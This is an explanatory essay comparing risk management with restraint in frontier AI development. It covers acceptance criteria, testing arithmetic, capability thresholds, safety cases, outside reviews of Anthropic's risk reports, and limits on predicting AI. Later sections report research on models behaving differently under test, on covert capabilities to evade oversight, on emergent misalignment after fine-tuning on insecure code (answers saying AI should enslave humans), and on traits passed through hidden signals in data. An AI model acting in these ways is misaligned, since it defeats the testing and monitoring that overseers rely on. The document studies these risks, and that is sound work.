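# Risk management and restraint in AI development: whether controlling a risk can replace declining to create it

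## What is the difference between managing a risk and refusing to create it?

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong with an activity, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the danger to a level judged acceptable. Restraint means deciding not to do the activity, or to delay it. Both apply when a company decides whether to train a powerful AI model, because by training it the company creates whatever danger the model poses.

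Suppose a company has the chips and data to train a model much stronger than the one it now sells. Its staff expect the new model to speed up drug research, but they also suspect it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The company can manage the risk by training the model and adding safeguards, such as tests before release, filters on its answers and monitoring of its users. Or it can exercise restraint and not train the model. Much of the argument about the pace of AI concerns when safeguards are good enough to make restraint unnecessary.

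The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose definitions India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). A hazard is a source of potential harm, in this case the trained model. ISO defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Safety engineers use a narrower sense, the probability of harm to people combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) puts that narrower sense first for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks. A safeguard (ISO's word is "control") is a measure that changes the risk, and residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place.

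In notes to these definitions, the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect, and that residual risk can include unidentified risk. A company that announces a low residual risk is therefore reporting only on the risk it has identified.

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages:

1. **Planning.** The company sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for an acceptable risk. It might decide that the model must give a novice no more help with pathogens than a textbook does.
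2. **Identification.** It looks for sources of risk and the events they could lead to, including misuse that nobody intends but anyone could foresee.
3. **Analysis.** It gathers evidence on likelihood and severity, for instance by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares the results with the criteria from the planning stage.
5. **Mitigation.** It reduces the risk until the criteria are met, perhaps by taking certain papers out of the training data.

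The criteria come first because a company that picks its limit after seeing the results can always pass. In some industries the limit is a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of death. AI developers have less to build on. Ziosi and colleagues report that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

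### Avoidance as a kind of risk management

Managing a risk and refusing to create it overlap, because refusal is a standard option in risk management. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline known as ISO 31000, lists avoidance first among its options for risk treatment. Avoidance means "deciding not to start or continue" the activity that creates the risk. The other options are to take more risk in pursuit of an opportunity, remove the source, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk (through insurance, for example), or knowingly keep it.

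Neither ISO nor the British government's guidance, *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (current version June 2025), ranks these options. *The Orange Book* gives nearly the same list, adds "if feasible" to avoidance, and calls for officials to balance the benefits of each treatment against its costs. It also states that public bodies cannot be risk averse and succeed. A manager who follows this guidance may refuse an activity but is not encouraged to.

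Safety engineers rank their options. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), sets out five levels and recommends working from the top down. NIOSH wrote it for workplaces, and the last column below applies it to the pathogen example.

| Level | Workplace example | Rough equivalent for the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Do not train the model |
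| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Train a narrower model for drug research |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation | Remove pathogen data from training; block dangerous answers |
| Administrative controls | Staff training, limits on access | Vet customers and monitor their use |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | Vaccines and other defences for the public |

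Elimination comes first because no exposure can occur once the hazard is gone. Administrative rules and protective equipment come last because they depend on people doing the right thing every day. NIOSH adds that elimination is hard to fit into an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest choice at the design stage. This applies well to AI. Before training, elimination means giving up a model the company does not yet have. After training, the company has spent the money and customers are waiting, and if a copy of the model has leaked, elimination may be impossible.

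The hierarchy also fits AI less well because eliminating the hazard can mean losing the product. A printer can give up solvent-based ink and keep printing, but the biological knowledge that makes a general-purpose model useful to a drug researcher may also help a poisoner. NIOSH's ranking does not settle how much benefit is worth giving up, but an engineer who follows it has to explain why elimination was impracticable. An engineer using ISO's list does not, because the list doesn't rank avoidance above insurance.

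### Forms of restraint, and who has to exercise it

"Do not train the model" can mean delaying the work, pausing it conditionally, banning one class of system, or renouncing the technology permanently. In a conditional pause, the developer commits to stop if specified safeguards are not ready when the system reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer has chosen in advance. A ban on one class of system, such as programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, does not restrict the rest of the field. People who argue against "a pause" often have permanent renunciation in mind, while those who argue for one may want only a delay of some months.

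No matter who exercises restraint, its effect depends on whether anyone else can build the same thing. The Bureau of Indian Standards defines risk avoidance as a decision to stay out of an activity so as not to be exposed to a particular risk. This definition concerns the exposure of the organisation making the decision. A print shop owner who stops using the solvent also removes the source of the workers' exposure, so the difference between avoiding a risk and removing its source hardly matters there. When a developer declines to train a model, it removes its own contribution to the risk, but the public is still exposed to the models that other developers train. ISO's list accordingly has separate entries for avoiding the activity and removing the source.

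Suppose five developers each run an independent 2 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one developer withdraws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent, so most of the risk remains. Withdrawing would help less if that developer was the most careful of the five and its customers moved to the others. It would help more if the others also withdrew. If the developer was so far ahead that nobody else could build the system for years, withdrawing would eliminate the risk for as long as its lead lasted.

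### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

That arithmetic used a figure of 2 per cent, but a real company may have no honest way to get such a figure. The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) explains when such figures are available. Some bottles in a champagne cellar burst. Nobody can predict which ones, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a cost like labour and passes it on to the customer. Fire insurance turns losses on buildings into a similarly regular cost by pooling many owners. Knight called measurable chances of this kind "risk" and chances that nobody can measure "uncertainty", which is now usually known as Knightian uncertainty.

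Measuring a probability requires a class of similar cases. One can calculate the odds of a fair die from its shape, and one can count fires among thousands of buildings. Where neither method works, Knight thought, people rely on an estimate, which is a judgement about the particular situation, and he believed that most real decisions rest on such judgements. A company about to train the first model of its kind has no long run of earlier cases to count, so its "2 per cent" would be an estimate in Knight's sense, even if it looks precise.

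John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in a 1937 article. His examples of uncertain matters included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Of such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the passage in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), but misdates it to 1921. He takes Knightian uncertainty to mean that people can name the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them, and says some people place catastrophe from AI in this category.

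Ignorance is a deeper lack of knowledge, in which people cannot even say what kinds of harm to expect. When manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930, nobody had considered damage to the ozone layer, even as an unlikely outcome. Chemists did not work out the mechanism until the 1970s.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that anyone can be pressed into giving a probability for anything. Sunstein answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. That seems right, although it leaves open how unreliable an estimate has to be before people should ignore it. Sunstein calls uncertainty "bounded" in intermediate cases, where people know only that a probability lies within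 a range, such as 10 to 20 per cent.

Sunstein also points out that, with time and study, ignorance may turn into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, which is an argument for waiting. He has in mind regulators who put off a decision, usually while the activity continues, whereas a developer who waits has not yet created the hazard. The same argument for better information can therefore support either letting AI development continue or holding it back. In both cases, waiting has downsides that are hard to calculate without the information people are waiting for.

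### When is a risk controllable?

A risk is therefore controllable if people can identify it in advance, estimate it well enough to compare it with a limit, and correct the problem if the estimate is wrong. Ignorance prevents them from identifying the risk, and Knightian uncertainty prevents them from estimating it well enough. They can correct the problem only if the damage stays small and slow enough for them to learn from it.

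A champagne producer can easily manage the risk of bursting bottles because it knows about them, counts them, and can buy thicker glass. People began using chlorofluorocarbons without identifying the danger or estimating its size, but correction was still possible, and governments phased the chemicals out after decades of damage. The company's staff have identified the danger from pathogens and can partly estimate its size through trials with novices. If they have underestimated it, they can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but that would not undo the release of a disease.

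How precise a risk estimate must be depends on the limit. An estimate of between 1 and 10 per cent is precise enough if the limit is one in a million, because the whole range is above it. If the limit is 5 per cent, the same estimate doesn't show whether the risk exceeds it.

A risk can meet all three conditions for being controllable and still be too large to take. If it fails one, that alone does not establish that nobody should build the system. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as a precautionary principle that serious threats warrant protection before anyone has proved them.

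### Joy and Kurzweil on relinquishment

In an early public version of the dispute, Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shared the danger that their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. He thought technical defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that commercial technologies would be much harder to police.

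In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but thought the remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology came from a drive towards smaller parts across all of industry, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project, and that its benefits and risks were hard to separate. He thought broad bans would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build physical machines able to replicate in the natural environment. Regulation, surveillance and technical defences would address the remaining risks.

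Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up, and put their damage at less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit from computers. This is weak support for the cases that worried Joy. Engineers learned to stop computer viruses by suffering outbreaks and repairing the damage, so the comparison holds only if correction is possible. Kurzweil replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator, but even if it did, the response could come too late.

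His case for narrow bans is stronger, at least where someone can identify the dangerous feature before anyone builds it, as was easy with self-replication. Joy's broader relinquishment does not require picking out the dangerous designs in advance, but it gives up the harmless ones as well.

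## How do engineers decide that a risk is acceptable, and can that be done for AI?

In engineering, an acceptance criterion is the limit that residual risk has to meet. Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical criteria for decades, but AI developers have so far mostly used alternatives.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration expects makers of large passenger aircraft to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable". Its guidance defines that as a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one catastrophe per ten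 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per hour.

The guidance also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the engineers think that failure is. This protects passengers against mistakes in the engineers' estimates.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two levels. Above the upper one a risk is unacceptable. Below the lower one it is broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not normally press for further reductions. Two of its targets for accidents at a nuclear site are these:

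| Risk, per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person living off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

If designers cannot get the risk from a proposed plant below the upper level, nobody should build it, however much electricity it would generate. Risk management then leads to restraint, at a level everyone involved knows beforehand.

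Both regulators had existing information to work from. The aviation figure depends on a long record of accidents and a fairly complete list of the ways an aircraft can fail. Developers of advanced AI have neither, so if they adopted the same figure, they could not justify it with the same reasoning.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two nuclear levels, British law requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

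Suppose a filter would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, at a plant with 40 years left to run. On average the filter prevents 0.00009 × 10 × 40 = 0.036 deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £72,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a filter that costs £500,000. But if a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, which here is £720,000, the operator must fit the filter. Inspectors usually check whether the operator follows the good practice of similar plants before they turn to such calculations.

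An AI developer could adopt part of this without any numbers. If removing a few hundred papers from the training data has almost no downside and might keep a novice from making a pathogen, the developer should remove them, even if nobody can measure the effect. But ALARP applies only to risks below the unacceptable level. A developer that has taken every practicable precaution may still have a residual risk far above any limit a nuclear regulator would allow, and the precautions don't make that risk acceptable.

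### How many tests a limit requires

The obvious way to show that a system meets a numerical limit is to run it many times and count the failures. A short calculation gives the number of runs needed.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

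(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3.0 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the smallest n is about 3/p. Testing for a limit of one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and testing for a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total.

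Under the same rule, demonstrating the aviation limit would take 3 billion hours of failure-free flight. That is more than 340,000 years for one aircraft, or more than 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have failed the test at least 95 per cent of the time, not that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below p. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, found that if a tester knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours. More generally, its chance of surviving s more hours is t/(t + s). For the chance of failure in the next hour to be as low as one in a billion, the tester must already have watched the program run for about a billion hours without failing. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of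 Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend. They also examined two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, but this also required too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

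Separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Engineers could test for independence directly, but at very low failure rates that would take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

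AI developers face a version of this problem when they stack safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its answers and a system that monitors its users might each miss one attack in a hundred. Together they would miss only one in a million if attacks that got past one safeguard were no more likely than others to get past the next. But a disguised request may well get past all three.

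Aviation regulators certify software by how its makers developed it, rather than by counting its failures. Engineers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and for the most critical programs they must test every condition that affects a decision in the code. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require the measurement, so engineers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce the risk further. AI developers have a harder problem. They can't inspect a large neural network the way aviation engineers inspect code, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote to meet a requirement.

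### What AI testing does to the arithmetic

A developer can run three million trials by putting questions to a model and having another model grade the answers. But the 3/p rule depends on assumptions that such tests rarely meet.

The trials have to resemble real use. An aircraft meets roughly the same weather whatever anyone intends, but someone trying to make a pathogen will reword a request until it works. The average failure rate over a million ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to that person's chances of succeeding. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently, a possibility that Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports from the developer's own risk assessment.

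The trials also have to be independent. If a tester generates 3 million questions by rephrasing a hundred originals, the results may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials. Failures in use are also linked, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, and once one person publishes a wording that defeats the safeguards, thousands of others can use it.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its context, how people prompt it, and the tools and other software connected to it. Someone who gives the model access to a laboratory's ordering system has built a new system, and the old clean record may not apply to it. Developers also replace their models every few months.

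Finally, a clean record is evidence of safety only if the tester would notice a failure. A crash is obvious, but if a model has put a subtle weakness into security software, the tester may mark the answer as correct.

A proven limit on the failure rate per use can still allow too many failures when use is heavy. Suppose a developer has shown that its safeguards fail on fewer than one in a million dangerous requests. With a thousand such requests a day, the developer should expect no more than one failure in about three years, but if automated attackers make a million a day, there could be as many as one a day on average.

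### Capability thresholds

AI developers cannot measure the probability of catastrophe, so they measure what their models can do. A developer picks an ability that would make some catastrophe much easier to cause, tests each new model for it, and adds specified safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set two thresholds for such abilities. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

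OpenAI applied these thresholds to GPT-6.2 Astra, rating it Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The company still released the model in November 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Reaching a threshold thus triggers precautions but does not by itself stop a release.

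Unlike an acceptance criterion, a capability threshold does not account for how likely anyone is to misuse the capability or how much safeguards reduce the danger. A highly capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none, and this would not be clear from their capability ratings alone.

It is also unclear which results would cross some thresholds. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos 5.2 model would help teams of experts with difficult biological work. Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the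 company knew what higher number would have changed it. This is a good objection because developers have to set an acceptance criterion before they see the results.

Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that safety practices now emerging at AI companies often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. They distinguish this problem from scientific disagreement about how to assess frontier AI and from companies' failure to carry out steps that everyone accepts. The distinction matters for thresholds because more research may produce better biology tests, but it will not settle how much pandemic risk a company may impose on the public.

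Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung conceded much of this in the best defence of capability thresholds, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They argued that limits on risk are better in principle but that present estimates are too unreliable to decide individual cases. They proposed that companies first state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make day-to-day decisions by testing for those capabilities. This seems the right order. Aviation does much the same when it replaces a failure rate nobody can measure with rules engineers can check.

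Thresholds have another advantage while models are still weak. If tests show convincingly that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the developer doesn't need to know how many people want to make one or how well the model's filters work. This advantage disappears once a model can provide that help.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline is often what competitors already offer. If three rival models already explain a dangerous laboratory technique, a fourth that explains it equally well may add almost no risk.

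The weakness is that the baseline moves, because each developer measures its own increase from a level that earlier releases have already raised. Suppose every developer follows the rule that a new model may add at most 10 per cent to the risk from the models already available. Five developers each release five models, and each release uses the full allowance. All 25 releases comply with the rule, but the total risk is then 1.1²⁵ times what it was at the start, or nearly eleven times as high. If the yearly chance of catastrophe began at 1 in 1,000, it is now about 1 in 90, although no developer ever had to report an increase of more than 10 per cent.

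Nobody intended the total risk or was responsible for checking it. A nuclear regulator avoids this by limiting the total risk from a site, so a new reactor can add only as much risk as the existing ones leave under the limit. For AI, the equivalent would be to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the level of risk before any such model existed, or to limit the total risk across all developers.

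There is still a serious case for using marginal risk, which measures what a single company's decision changes. That may be very little when rivals already sell equivalent models. A developer that looked only at total risk would have to stop whenever its competitors behaved badly enough. One reply is that "someone else will do it anyway" is true for each of the five developers only because the other four are acting on the same reasoning.

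Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to what one company's release will do, but a poor guide to whether the resulting total risk is acceptable. A company can report both marginal and absolute risk. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic is supposed to be candid about absolute risk in its regular risk reports, even where the marginal risk is small, under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its voluntary safety policy). Reporting absolute risk at least makes its rise visible, though it does not oblige anyone to stop.

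### Structured safety arguments

The third substitute is a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough, broken into claims with the evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, which it could not do by completing a checklist written for platforms in general. This makes the method attractive for AI, which has few settled standards to check against.

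Safety cases can go badly wrong when the people preparing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

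Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a misaligned model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of July 15, including one the company used only internally. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automated filters.

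The August argument on misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that if it has, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent the worst harm. An aircraft engineer would want numbers instead of these phrases. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000, so their estimates for that claim alone would differ by a factor of fifty.

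The claims also depend on one another. Much of the evidence is that Anthropic has looked for serious misalignment and not found it. That is reassuring only if models cannot hide it, so the company first argues that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around oversight undetected. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that it may have underestimated these capabilities. If it has, several other claims become weaker at the same time, much as separately written programs fail on the same hard input.

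### Outside reviews of Anthropic's case

Outside reviewers are one protection against the Nimrod problem. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report in May 2026. The company had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

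In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

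The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to bring about a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training of the models to behave well. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

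Their most important criticism was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The 3/p rule also depends on a test's ability to detect failures. Thirty thousand clean trials are good evidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, because a system that failed that often would almost certainly have failed at least once during the trials. If a dangerous model would probably have been rated "low" too, the rating is weak evidence of safety, even when it is correct.

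An argument that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited also has to be made again for each stronger model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of the company's private data, again agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy describes the relevant change as a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI assistance. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the speed-up for a later internal model at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because that range includes values both below and above 2, it is unclear whether the company has crossed the threshold.

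## How far can the behaviour of advanced AI be predicted?

To judge a risk before taking it, a developer has to predict something about its system. People who disagree about whether AI is predictable often have different predictions in mind. For a company about to train a model that knows a great deal of biology, there are at least four:

- **Individual actions:** exactly what the model will write in reply to a request, or do next in a long task.
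- **Outcomes:** whether its actions will achieve what the user wanted, and whether they will harm anyone.
- **Abilities:** whether the new model will be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.
- **Effects on society:** whether cures or outbreaks will become more common once millions of people can use it.

### Chess engines

A chess engine's actions are hard to predict, but the outcome of its games is easy. Anyone who could name a strong engine's moves in advance could play as well as the engine. Yet a spectator who barely knows the rules can safely bet on it to beat any human. The Elo system, which ranks chess players, even gives the odds. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

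E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best engines are roughly 800 points ahead of the best humans, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives the examples of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, two systems with superhuman skill at chess and Go. Their developers knew that the systems would try to win, but not which moves they would make.

Betting on a chess engine is safe because everyone knows its goal and the rules limit it to legal moves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a chess program generally does nothing but play chess, whereas a general-purpose system has learned many tasks and may form goals only indirectly related to its training. In an essay on predicting AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that developers cannot simply look up a trained system's goals. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth.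 It may have learned to solve labyrinths or to prefer red ground, and its behaviour in the labyrinth does not show which. If it prefers red ground, it will start painting the floor once it gets hold of red paint.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that no person can predict everything a superintelligence will do, even knowing its final goals:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
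2. The person could then make the same decisions.
3. That would make the person as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step assumes that the person works without help. A beginner can predict a chess engine's moves without being a grandmaster by running a copy of the engine on a second computer. Developers do something similar when they run a model in a test environment before release. This works less well outside chess, because the copy has to be run in the same situations as the original, and a language model's output is usually partly random.

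Even if every step of the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy grants that statistical methods can still do better than chance, and he concludes that AI can be made safer but not completely safe. Engineers can accept some remaining risk, since even aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is above zero.

He also discusses a possibility more serious for risk management, which is that a system might know facts that people don't and use them in a strategy that nobody would recognise in advance as successful. People would leave such a strategy off any list of the ways the system could do harm, and statistical estimates would not help because they cover only the harms that someone thought to count.

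Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no method could reliably predict whether even one particular highly intelligent system will do harm. Their premise is that nobody can know the result of their own deliberation with certainty before deliberating. If a simple method could predict whether an AI system would decide to do harm, the system could apply the method to itself and know its decision before deliberating, which contradicts the premise.

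But the method does not have to be simple. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that someone who knew enough about a person's brain could predict that person's choice of dinner, though the prediction would take more computation than the choice itself. Developers could likewise use more computing power to check a decision than the model used to make it. The premise is also about certainty, and most people can be nearly certain that no amount of reflection will lead them to poison a neighbour.

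### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, sets a different limit on prediction. It applies to any behaviour that some programs show and others don't, such as printing the word "attack" at some point. No procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it behaves that way.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a perfect detector existed for programs that print "attack". To find out whether some program P finishes, someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack" if P finishes. Applying the detector to the new program would reveal whether P finishes, but Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a 2021 paper in which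 Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it will harm people.

The theorem does not rule out verifying a particular program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, by the same reasoning, no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program is a working calculator, yet people build reliable calculators by writing programs they can check. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took around 20 person-years.

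Klein's team could state precisely what the program should do, and they designed it with the proof in mind. Nobody has a precise specification of "does no harm", and developers do not design today's general-purpose models to make such proofs possible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a highly intelligent system could probably carry out any computation, given enough storage, so the theorem's limits apply to it unless engineers find a way to restrict it. They place the burden of finding that restriction on developers. That seems fair, but it still leaves open the possibility that engineers will solve the verification problem.

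### Emergent misalignment

Without proofs, developers have to rely on experiments, and one experiment surprised the researchers who ran it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first released the result in February 2025 and later extended it, as they describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

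After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models showed almost no effect, so tests on a weak model would have given little warning about a strong one.

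Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the intent implied by the examples as well as their content. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 models they tested with downloadable weights, both very large, showed it consistently. They also point out that Betley's team chose its eight questions after seeing which answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed beforehand, the rate was 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent on those eight.

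A single rate of misbehaviour also doesn't show what kinds of misbehaviour to expect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so a developer who knows only that 5 per cent of a model's answers are bad does not know whether to expect flattery or help with weapons.

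Training data that looks harmless can still make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that models gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on scatological ones. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences that a misaligned model had produced. The training could pass on the misalignment even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

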